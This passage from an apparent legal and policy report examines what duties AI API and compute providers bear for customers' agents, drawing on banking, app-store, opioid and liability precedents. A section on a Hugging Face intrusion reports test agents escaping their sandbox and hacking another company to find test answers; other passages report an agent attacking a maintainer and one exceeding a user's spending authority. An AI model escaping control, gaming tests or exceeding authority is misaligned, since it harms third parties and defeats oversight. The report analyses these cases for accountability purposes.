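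Apple took 30% of developers' sales in its App Store. Some developers made free games in which children could buy things without realising they were spending real money. Apple did not explain to parents that entering a password allowed unlimited purchases for 15 minutes, and one child spent $2,600 on a single game. In 2012 the FTC told Apple and other platforms to do more. Later that year the FTC found that the share of children's games in Apple's store with such purchases had risen from 11% to 30% in ten months.

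Meanwhile, parents had seen the charges on their bills, complained to journalists and sued. Apple settled their lawsuit in February 2013 and began to explain purchases more clearly. In 2014 it agreed to pay $32.5 million to affected customers and accepted a 20-year order. Bendix and MacKay report that Apple has policed its store carefully since then, although their main evidence is that it avoided further investigations.

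Facebook gave app developers access to data on their users and their users' friends. In 2012 the FTC ordered Facebook to describe this access accurately and check how developers protected the data. But in 2015 Facebook secretly let dozens of developers keep collecting data on users' friends, and it did not vet those developers. When Facebook learned that a developer had misused data, a manager typically called to ask for assurances and did nothing more. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica collected data on about 87 million people through a personality test that only 270,000 took.

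Facebook's own account of its policing looked much better. *The New Gatekeepers* describes a November 2012 report in which Facebook told the FTC about a programme of questionnaires and security audits. In 2018, Facebook's outside auditor summarised the requirements for developers by citing the company's published policies. The FTC could not have learned from either document what happened when a developer broke the rules. Facebook promised to restrict access only after newspapers exposed Cambridge Analytica in March 2018. The following year, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and required annual independent audits.

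Bendix and MacKay attribute the difference to whether victims could notice the misconduct. Parents saw Apple's charges on their credit card bills, but Facebook's users could not see developers copying their data. This is plausible, but two companies are a small sample, and Apple may also have had less to lose. Apple could fix most of the problem by changing a few screens, whereas access to data attracted developers to Facebook's network.

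People harmed by an AI agent would often know about the harm but not which API provider was involved. A shop that loses money to a fraudulent agent, for example, has no bill naming the provider. Its complaint would reach the provider only if the agent carried an identifier, like the ones Indian exchanges attach to algorithmic orders.

### Private companies as public enforcers

Van Loo calls companies with such duties enforcer-firms, and finds them in banking, oil and pharmaceuticals as well as technology. They have more staff than their regulators. The FTC had about 1,100 employees to cover the whole economy when Facebook was hiring thousands of reviewers. They also learn about their business partners through routine dealings with them.

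Van Loo's banking cases show that companies adapt to monitoring. Citibank reviewed recordings of calls by a telemarketing firm it had hired. The telemarketers knew which calls Citibank would review and used a misleading script only on the others. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, fined Citibank $35 million in 2015. A customer who knows which of an agent's requests a provider will examine could likewise confine misuse to the others.

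Regular examination by regulators can improve enforcement by companies. The CFPB criticised credit reporting companies for not checking the businesses that supplied their data. Two years later, it found that the companies had improved their monitoring and set up procedures to stop accepting data from suppliers that broke the rules. This finding doesn't show how many errors remained in people's credit records. In a 2020 review for Jotwell, an online law journal, Kristin Hickman observed that there was little evidence on whether enforcer-firms are effective.

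Van Loo's main warning is that enforcer-firms can punish businesses with little accountability. An agency that punishes a business must follow procedures, disclose many of its records and defend its decision in court. A company that removes the same business from its platform usually has none of these obligations, even if an agency pushed it to act. US courts rarely treat private companies as part of the state. Van Loo therefore wants agencies to supervise enforcer-firms closely and suggests requiring these firms to publish reports on their enforcement.

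Policing can also give a company an advantage over its competitors. Van Loo worries that enforcer-firms could write rules that harm smaller rivals or use the confidential information they collect. An API provider that sells its own shopping agent, for example, would have a commercial reason to be strict with a customer that sells a better one.

### Opioid distributors

Since 1971, US rules have required distributors, which sell painkillers and other drugs to pharmacies, to detect suspicious orders of controlled drugs and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The rules define suspicious orders as those that are unusual in size or frequency or that depart substantially from a normal pattern. In letters in 2006 and 2007, the DEA told distributors not to ship a suspicious order unless they had investigated it and resolved the suspicion. It also rejected the practice of sending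 monthly lists of large orders after they had shipped.

The shipment data are unusually good because distributors must report their opioid sales to the DEA. In 2018 a US House committee found that distributors had sent 20.8 million opioid pills over about a decade to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of around 3,000 people. That is about 7,000 pills per resident. Some customers came from outside the town, but orders of this size should have been easy to notice.

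McKesson, one of the largest drug distributors, paid $13.25 million in 2008, little more than an hour of its revenue, to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders. Over the next five years, according to the US Justice Department, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado and reported 16 as suspicious. It paid another $150 million in 2017. In 2022 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen finalised a settlement to pay states and local governments up to $21 billion over 18 years.

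Another weakness was that each distributor saw only its own sales, although a pharmacy could buy from several. The DEA had the combined data but did not begin giving distributors useful information about a pharmacy's other suppliers until 2018. The 2022 settlement goes further by creating an independent clearinghouse to combine the three companies' data. Similarly, when a customer divides a harmful task among several API providers, each provider sees only its own part.

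Stricter limits have also affected patients. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that pharmacies were struggling to obtain controlled drugs, including some for anxiety and attention disorders, because they had reached their distributors' limits. The settlement restricted what distributors could tell pharmacies about those limits, to stop pharmacies from adjusting their orders to stay just below them. But this also made it hard for pharmacists with a good reason for ordering more to know how much they could order.

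Opioid prescriptions in the US fell by more than 40% between 2012 and 2020, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but deaths from opioid overdoses roughly tripled as heroin and then illegal fentanyl spread. Prescriptions fell for many reasons, including new medical guidelines, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the distributors' duty. But they show that restricting one source of supply may not reduce harm if users can switch to a more dangerous one.

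### Features of the better results

The four regimes differ in ways that help to explain their results.

| Gatekeeper | What triggers action | Feedback from the authority | Penalty for wrongly acting against a customer | Customer's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Its own suspicion, or cash above $10,000 | Irregular | Usually none | None against a secret report |
| Website | A copyright complaint | Little | Usually none | Counter-notice, seldom used |
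| App platform | FTC orders, complaints or press reports | Investigations and some audits | Usually none | Depends on the platform |
| Opioid distributor | Unusual size, frequency or pattern | Little before 2018 | Usually none | Depends on the distributor |

Clear triggers help when they identify real harm. FinCEN's programme for fraud victims starts with a specific payment and recovers a substantial share of the money. The $10,000 cash threshold is just as clear, but it produces more than 20 million reports a year that investigators mostly ignore. For an API provider, a complaint from a business that an agent has attacked would be a better trigger than a fixed number of requests, which many harmless agents would exceed.

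The evidence is strongest for giving gatekeepers feedback. Italian banks filed more reports after inspections that led to action, and the share of useful reports did not fall. Credit reporting companies improved after their examiner criticized them. A regulator could tell API providers which of their reports led to an investigation and which suspended customers turned out to be harmless. Brokers learned much of what the market access rule required from penalties, which is slower and more expensive than learning from feedback.

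None of the four regimes seriously penalises gatekeepers for both kinds of error. Takáts's reporting fee would do so for banks, but no one has tested it on a large scale. A regulator of API providers could instead check a sample of their decisions and penalise a high false positive rate as well as missed misuse. This would also discourage providers from refusing whole categories of customers.

An appeal works only if the customer knows about the decision and can realistically challenge it. Many users can't realistically challenge a decision under the copyright procedure, and bank customers aren't told about secret reports. A suspended operator should at least learn which account or activity caused the suspension and have someone review it quickly, though the provider could withhold details that would help a wrongdoer evade the check. Even a good appeal comes too late for a business that needs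 its agent the same day, so providers should use temporary limits where they can and suspend completely only on stronger evidence.

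## What statutes and courts already ask of API providers

Neither the United States nor the EU has an equivalent of the market access rule for API providers. Their responsibility for a customer's agent depends mostly on general law about accomplices, negligence and defective products, which the EU has supplemented with its AI Act.

### Knowingly helping a wrongdoer

A company that helps someone commit a wrong can share liability for it, but US courts require a good deal of knowledge and intent. In the leading case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, victims of an ISIS attack in Turkey sued Facebook, Google and Twitter for letting the terrorist group use their platforms to recruit members, raise money and spread its views (Mayer Brown, 2023). In May 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the platforms, holding that aiding and abetting under the federal terrorism statute requires "conscious, voluntary,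 and culpable participation" in the wrong.

The help must be knowing and substantial. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that courts weigh the two together, so a plaintiff with weak evidence of one needs stronger evidence of the other. Failing to act counts for little. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, general knowledge that terrorists may be using a service open to everyone is not enough either. The committee adds that courts could apply the same reasoning to other laws on aiding and abetting.

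An API provider with 10,000 clients can be fairly sure that a few are fraudsters. If it does not know which ones and serves them on the same terms as everyone else, its position is much like Twitter's. If a shop reports that one account is placing orders on stolen cards and the provider ignores the report, the provider knows much more, but it is still supplying only its ordinary service, and leaving the account open is mostly a failure to act. To hold the provider liable, the shop would probably need to prove something more, such as that an employee showed the customer how to get around a fraud filter.

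The plaintiffs had not identified any duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service illegally. The Court accepted that such a duty might exist in some situations, and a statute could create one.

### Knowledge without intent in *Cox v. Sony*

In March 2026 the Supreme Court set an even higher bar for liability in copyright cases. Music companies had sent Cox Communications, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about piracy by its subscribers. They argued that Cox kept repeat infringers for their fees while cutting off customers who did not pay, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026).

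The Supreme Court reversed. Contributory infringement, meaning liability for someone else's copying, now requires intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a copyright owner can show intent in only two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts.
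- **A tailored service.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant use other than infringement.

The definitions come from the Court's opinion, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) summarises it. A provider is not liable merely because it knows that a customer will infringe. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, so an ordinary API would not count as tailored to infringement, whatever a particular customer does with it. A company that advertised its model as a way to copy a rival's textbooks would be inducing infringement.

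According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that the Court should have kept an older test, which asked whether the provider materially contributed to the infringement. Cox's 163,000 notices mattered a great deal under that test. She also wrote that other forms of secondary liability remain available.

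*Cox* concerns copyright and does not decide what happens when an agent commits fraud or breaks into a computer, but the law firm Knobbe Martens sees potential implications for generative AI services (Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*). The decision also gives companies less reason to meet the conditions of the copyright safe harbour, because they now have less to fear from ignoring a complaint.

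Aiding-and-abetting liability rightly requires more than knowing that some customers misuse a product. If that knowledge were enough, almost every large supplier would be an accomplice to someone's wrongdoing. Mayer Brown notes that plaintiffs have already brought such claims against banks, energy companies, drug makers and internet businesses. But a rule that protects a phone company from this liability also protects an API provider that has received a detailed, accurate complaint and done nothing.

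### Negligence after a warning

A negligence claim requires a duty of care but not intent, and US courts are generally reluctant to make one person responsible for controlling another. The exceptions often involve a special relationship or a defendant who created the danger, for example by handing car keys to a drunk friend.

A California case tests whether a warning can create such a duty. A woman suing as Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions. She reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling." She alleges that the company then took no further action and did not restrict his account. The user was later arrested on charges that included assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Doe's claims include negligence, design defect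 and failure to warn.

Her negligence claim is close to gatekeeper liability, since she is a third party and the provider could have closed one identified account. Unlike plaintiffs in most claims about agents, she also alleges that the product made the user more dangerous. A plaintiff would have a weaker case if a fraudster arrived with a finished plan and used a model only to write emails.

Plaintiffs have also claimed negligent undertaking, as in the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Under this doctrine, someone who voluntarily takes on a task to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. A provider that promises to monitor for fraud and does it badly might therefore be worse off than one that promises nothing, although the plaintiff usually has to show that the careless effort increased the danger or that somebody relied on it. Like the Prodigy ruling, the doctrine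 gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against ambitious promises.

### Whether a model is a product

Strict product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products. The doctrine traditionally covers goods, not services, and it is unsettled which of the two a chatbot is. Florida's suit against OpenAI has ten counts, including two for product liability, two for negligence and one for public nuisance. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the product liability theory as the most consequential.

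A company that supplies a model for someone else's product is further removed from any injury than the company that built the product. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses two lawsuits against Google and Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional companions. In the first, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida refused in May 2025 to dismiss a claim that treated Google as the maker of a component. The companies later settled, so no jury decided whether Google was liable. The ruling still suggests that a supplier cannot always avoid a product claim just because another company built the app.

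Negligence and product liability work best for physical injuries. In most states, someone who loses only money generally cannot recover under either theory without some further relationship to the defendant. This rules out many likely claims about purchasing agents. For example, a parts supplier that ships brake pads to a fraudster loses goods and revenue, but nobody is hurt.

Foreseeability is another obstacle. Yao points out that a developer cannot predict the sequence of steps an agent will take, and a user often cannot either. Some scholars reply that agents' errors are foreseeable as a class, even if a specific error is not. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty but thinks it does not settle how a court should divide the blame.

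Yao gives an example that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend. Yao would use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the man had authorised. That is a sensible way to divide responsibility between a user and a developer, but it works only if someone kept the log, which none of these liability doctrines requires in advance.

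### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996 with Section 230, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It does not protect a service that helped create the information. An API customer provides the prompt, but the provider's model composes the reply, so the provider would have a hard time arguing that the reply is someone else's.

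In *Gonzalez v. Google*, decided the same day as *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court declined to clarify Section 230, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Supreme Court Rules in Two Major Social Media Cases* reported. *Gonzalez* concerned recommendations of users' videos, so even a full ruling might not have settled how Section 230 applies to generative AI.

In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personalised attack on him after his project rejected its code. Yao notes that the operator had reportedly not reviewed the post. If the maintainer sued the API provider for defamation, the provider could argue that the operator supplied the instructions and published the result. The maintainer could answer that the model wrote every damaging sentence. Section 230 may matter less for other kinds of harm, because a claim that an agent stole a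 password or made a payment concerns the agent's actions rather than anything it published.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Civil Code section 1714.46). The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability. It can also present evidence that others were at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted.

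If the repair firm's agent opens a supplier's private price list with a password from an email and the supplier sues, AB 316 bars both the firm and the model's developer from arguing that the agent decided this by itself. The developer can still argue that the firm gave the agent access to its mailbox and that nobody could have expected this use of it. AB 316 doesn't create a new duty, so the supplier still has to prove negligence or some other ordinary claim.

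The statute's three verbs also fit some suppliers better than others. A company that trains a model and runs its API has clearly developed it. A cloud company that offers another developer's model through its own API may have "used" it, though a court could disagree. A compute provider that rents out bare servers has probably done none of the three.

Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It targets catastrophic risks, and loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A customer's fraud would not normally meet that threshold.

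### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places duties directly on the companies that develop general-purpose models. All of them must give the businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce those risks and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act.

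According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Code requires these developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The assessment must cover how a model behaves as part of an agent with tools, not just how it answers single questions. For example, a developer might give an agent a long customer service task and see whether it starts taking unintended actions as conditions change.

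These duties are substantial, but they concern very large-scale harm. A systemic risk must have a significant effect on the EU market or society and be able to spread along the chain of companies that use the model, so one customer ordering parts on stolen cards does not qualify. Access controls are among the possible safeguards, but Gardhouse and colleagues observe that once a customer has access, these controls do not influence how the customer builds a model into an agent.

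Companies that build or use AI systems face most of the Act's other duties only if the system is "high-risk", for instance because its intended purpose is to decide who gets into a school. The repair firm's purchasing agent is probably not high-risk. A general assistant is harder to classify. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, and a bare disclaimer would not be enough if those uses were still foreseeable. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for some products.

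Even where the high-risk rules apply, they fit agents poorly. They require an appropriate level of accuracy, which is easy to define for a program that recognises objects in photographs but hard to define for an agent whose task has no single correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict. The security rules list attacks such as tampering with training data, but they don't mention a series of individually harmless actions that together carry out a malicious plan.

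The larger problem is that the Act assigns duties to companies that often cannot see or control the relevant behaviour. A model developer cannot anticipate every combination of tools a customer will connect. The deployer perhaps has the most control over the agent because it chooses the tools and permissions. But its main duties are to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Misuse can also develop between mandatory external evaluations, and the Act does not require checks on an agent's actions comparable to a broker's pre-trade controls.

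### Component makers under EU product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), rather than the AI Act, provides for compensating victims. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Liability is strict, and software now counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet.

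The rule on component makers matters most to API providers. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the victim can claim from the maker of either one. Suppose a company sells households an agent that controls their heating by calling a model through an API. A fault in the model leads the agent to switch off a safety cut-out, and a boiler fire burns down a kitchen. The household could sue the seller, and also the API provider if a court regarded the model as a component. The provider would have a defence if the fault lay in the seller's design, for instance because the seller should never have let the agent control the cut-out. No contract between the two companies could take away the household's claim.

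This gives API providers an incentive to fix dangerous models, but the directive covers only some of the harm that agents cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes purely financial losses, as well as property and data that the owner uses exclusively for work. It would not help a parts supplier defrauded by a customer's agent. A model is also probably not defective just because a fraudster finds it useful.

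A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to win claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore remain under national law, and courts in different countries can reach opposite results on the same conduct, as German and French courts did with TÜV Rheinland.

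### The Hugging Face intrusion and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The public broadcaster KQED, relaying OpenAI's account, reports that the models inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the test's answers. Their instructions were to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. The agents got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

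California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in August and served the company with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded information from the company (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

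The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI had left out or removed safeguards that it builds into its public models, and that the company missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint describes similar attacks discovered later, including one on foreign government databases of health information and one that gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

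California relies on two legal theories. The first is its unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state argues that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control when it did not. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

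*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants civil penalties, the surrender of any profits from the practices at issue, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. The order may matter more than the penalties, because the unfair competition law allows at most $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000. The maximum would be much larger if the court counted each customer whom OpenAI misled.

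OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. But California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

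OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and chose the test environment, with no customer involved, so the case concerns its direct responsibility as the operator. Its position is like that of Knight Capital, whose own software sent the faulty orders, rather than that of Morgan Stanley, whose client sent them.

The case could still affect API providers indirectly. State and local governments brought public nuisance claims against opioid distributors, with mixed results in court, before the large settlements. If California wins on this theory, another state might try it against a provider that ignored repeated warnings about a customer's agents. That case would be harder to win because the provider could blame the customer who started the agents.

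### Contracts that leave the loss with the customer

While courts work out who is liable, large companies are settling part of the question in their terms of service. Wells Fargo told its customers in November that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). Under the new terms, quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the bank treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification".

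*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report of 18 November that Citi, PNC and Citizens had introduced similar terms or warnings, after JPMorgan and Bank of America announced such policies in October. Citi holds customers responsible even if criminals hack the agent and use the credentials they find, but customers who use Citi's own agents do not take on this extra liability.

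Citi's explanation is that customers should understand the risks of sharing their banking credentials, and banks do face a real difficulty. Panelists at a November conference discussed how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)). A bank that refunded every disputed purchase would be doing so without having seen the shopper's instructions.

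These terms may not be enforceable against consumers. US law caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, and a contract cannot waive that protection. The cap generally does not apply if the consumer gave the login to the person who made the transfer, and it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as such a person. Regulators are reportedly examining whether the banks are treating customers unfairly (PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026)). The cap does not cover business accounts, so the repair firm could not rely on it.

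An API provider can use its own contract in the same way. Suppose its terms limit its liability to the fees a customer paid in the past year, and the repair firm paid $600. If a fault in the model leads the agent to pay an $18,000 invoice twice, the firm can recover at most $600 from the provider. Together with the bank's terms, this limit leaves the firm with nearly all of the loss, although it is the smallest of the three companies.

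That may be reasonable when the operator was careless, since it chose the agent's permissions and could have required approval for large payments. But a contract binds only its parties, so it does not bind a stranger whom the agent harms. The operator's promise to cover the provider's losses is also worth little if the operator has no money.

### What remains when the customer is a fraudster

Suppose a fraudster opens an API account under a false name and sets up an agent to order brake pads with stolen cards. On day 20, a parts supplier traces the orders and sends the provider the evidence. The provider does not respond, and by day 60 the supplier has lost another $100,000.

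None of the laws above clearly required the provider to check the fraudster's identity on day 1. The provider acquired specific knowledge on day 20, but under *Taamneh* continuing an ordinary service is weak evidence of participation. A negligence claim has to overcome the lack of a clear duty and the usual bar on recovering purely financial losses. AB 316 does not help the supplier, because the provider can blame the customer without blaming the AI. In the EU, the fraud is too small to be a systemic risk, and the supplier cannot use the Product Liability Directive because it is a company. The supplier's best claim is against the fraudster, whom it probably cannot find.

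A gatekeeper duty would be most useful between day 1 and day 60. It could require the provider to know who holds an account, examine credible complaints within a fixed time, restrict an account when the evidence justifies it, and keep enough records to show what it did. A regulator could penalise the provider for ignoring the complaint, without having to prove that the provider wanted the fraud to succeed or wait for someone to be hurt. It would also give plaintiffs the independent duty that those in *Taamneh* lacked. Yao cites a section of the Restatement (Second) of Torts under which a person can be liable for substantially assisting a harmful result while breaching such a duty.

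The case for a new duty is weaker where existing law already applies to the party in control. California did not need a new duty to sue OpenAI over the company's own agents, and a household injured by a defective model has a claim under the EU directive.

Legislators would also have to decide whether the parts supplier gets its money back. Under a duty copied from the market access rule, the supplier would still be out $100,000 even if the provider paid a fine. To let the supplier recover that money, a statute would have to give victims their own right to sue and specify whether they could recover purely financial losses.

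## What compute providers can see and must check

A compute provider that rented a server to the fraudster with stolen cards would also have had no clear duty to check the customer's identity, although identity checks are the part of gatekeeping that compute providers can do best. Most proposals for compute providers therefore focus on identifying customers, usually those who rent enough chips to train a very large AI model.

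### What a provider records without reading customer data

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small compute providers and interviewed six providers about the data they collect. In the table below, a cluster is a group of linked machines that work on a task together.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
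|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, internet (IP) address, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, usually by running more slowly |
| Single machine | How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some do | Partly, usually by running more slowly |
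| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

The most reliable information is therefore about the machines, because the provider measures that itself. The customer supplies the name and address.

A compute provider can recognise a large training run from technical records without seeing the model. In 2024, a company training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would typically have used tens of thousands of specialised AI chips at a fairly constant rate. The machines would have exchanged data in regular patterns and had little contact with the internet. A company running a chatbot leaves a different record because its machines receive questions and send answers all day.

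Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. In one study that Heim and colleagues describe, the software was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads based on ten different model designs. Researchers in this field mostly ran the workloads themselves, on only a few types of machine, so the software would probably do worse on real customers' workloads. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. A provider that wrongly flagged 5% of 10,000 harmless workloads would send 500 false reports to the regulator.

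An agent is much harder to recognise. The server running the repair firm's purchasing agent exchanges small amounts of data with an API provider, and a homework app or translation service would produce similar traffic.

### What encryption hides

Customers usually encrypt data sent over the internet, and often encrypt stored data too. Encryption hides the text of an agent's requests, but not the destination or amount of its traffic.

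A program usually has to decrypt data before working on it, so the data is readable in the server's memory. Providers promise in their contracts not to look at it, except for limited purposes such as maintenance or complying with a legal order. Confidential computing replaces this promise with a technical barrier. A protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, hides code and data from the provider even while the program runs. Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip has this feature, and cloud companies increasingly offer it.

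The provider of a confidential server still knows who rents it, which chips it contains and how many hours it runs. The provider could still comply with a rule based on those facts, but not with one that required it to read an agent's instructions.

Confidential computing might also help a regulator. A customer could use it to prove one fact about a program, such as that a model had passed a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated these techniques in commercial use. An agent's operator would also need to know in advance which fact to prove, and a chip cannot certify that an agent will not commit fraud.

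### Know-your-customer checks for large training runs

Egan and Heim (2023) worked out a detailed scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, after Microsoft had called for know-your-customer checks on AI. They wanted the US government to set a threshold for the total amount of computation a customer buys, initially around the amount used to train GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. A provider can calculate a customer's total from its bills, because it charges by the hour for each chip.

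For customers above the threshold, the provider would:

- collect the company's registration documents, its directors' names and the identity of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it;
- check these details against government registries;
- ask what the computing power is for, and watch for usage that doesn't fit the answer;
- report customers who match a "high-risk" profile, such as those on a US trade blacklist or with unclear funding;
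- keep records of whom it served and whom it refused.

Egan and Heim argue that renting out computing power gives a government finer control than selling chips. Nobody can recall a chip after it has left the country, but a provider can cut off a remote customer at any time.

The scheme would cost little compared with the projects it covers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. If a thorough investigation of a customer cost $10,000, it would add 0.02% to that cost. But the same investigation would cost far more than the repair firm spends on its server in a year.

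Heim and colleagues widened the proposal the following year by describing four roles for compute providers. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information that lets investigators trace an incident to a customer. As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether those customers are using their machines roughly as declared. As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

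For agents, record keeping is probably the most useful of the four. Suppose an agent on a rented server breaks into a parts supplier's price list. The supplier's records show the IP address the attack came from, and the compute provider can match that address to an account. This gives the supplier someone to sue only if the provider verified the account holder's identity, rather than accepting a false name and a stolen card.

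Compute providers already enforce rules by closing accounts, which Heim and colleagues consider highly feasible. The researchers also suggest that providers could disable an AI system that spreads between machines like a computer worm, but say that a provider cannot currently stop a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider could shut down the repair firm's server within minutes, but someone else would probably have to tell it that the agent was causing harm.

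### Why a size threshold misses an agent

The case for checking large customers is strong because training a frontier model requires so many chips. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days to reach it, and very few customers can rent that many.

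The purchasing agent needs almost nothing by comparison, because its program spends most of its time waiting for the model's replies. Suppose, generously, that the program keeps one ordinary processor core busy day and night at 10 billion operations a second. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the total is:

**10¹⁰ × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 7.8 × 10¹⁶ operations**

Generating the model's replies takes more computation, but the API provider's machines do that work. As a common rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters and the agent makes 1,000 requests a day, each with 5,000 tokens in total. One request then takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 5,000, or 10¹⁵ operations, and 90 days of requests take 9 × 10¹⁹.

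| Work over 90 days | Operations | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program, on its rented server | 7.8 × 10¹⁶ | Less than a billionth |
| The model's replies, on the API provider's machines | 9 × 10¹⁹ | Less than a millionth |
| A frontier training run at the threshold | 10²⁶ | All of it |

The assumptions about the agent are illustrative, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of 1,000. An operator who ran 1,000 such agents with an open-weight model on rented chips, instead of through an API, would still need less than a thousandth of the threshold.

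Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because a regulator would have to lower it by a factor of more than a billion to include the agent's program, and it would then cover practically everyone who rents a server. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss some dangerous uses of smaller models. They argue that monitoring all AI computing would produce too much information to be useful and heavily burden the industry. Their proposal also excludes the computing power needed to run models rather than train them.

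The amount of computation used to train a model is a reasonable though imperfect sign of danger, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Once an agent is running, the harm it can do depends more on what it can access than on how much computation it uses. A small program with a stolen password and a payment credential can cause more damage than a large cluster that predicts the weather.

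### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

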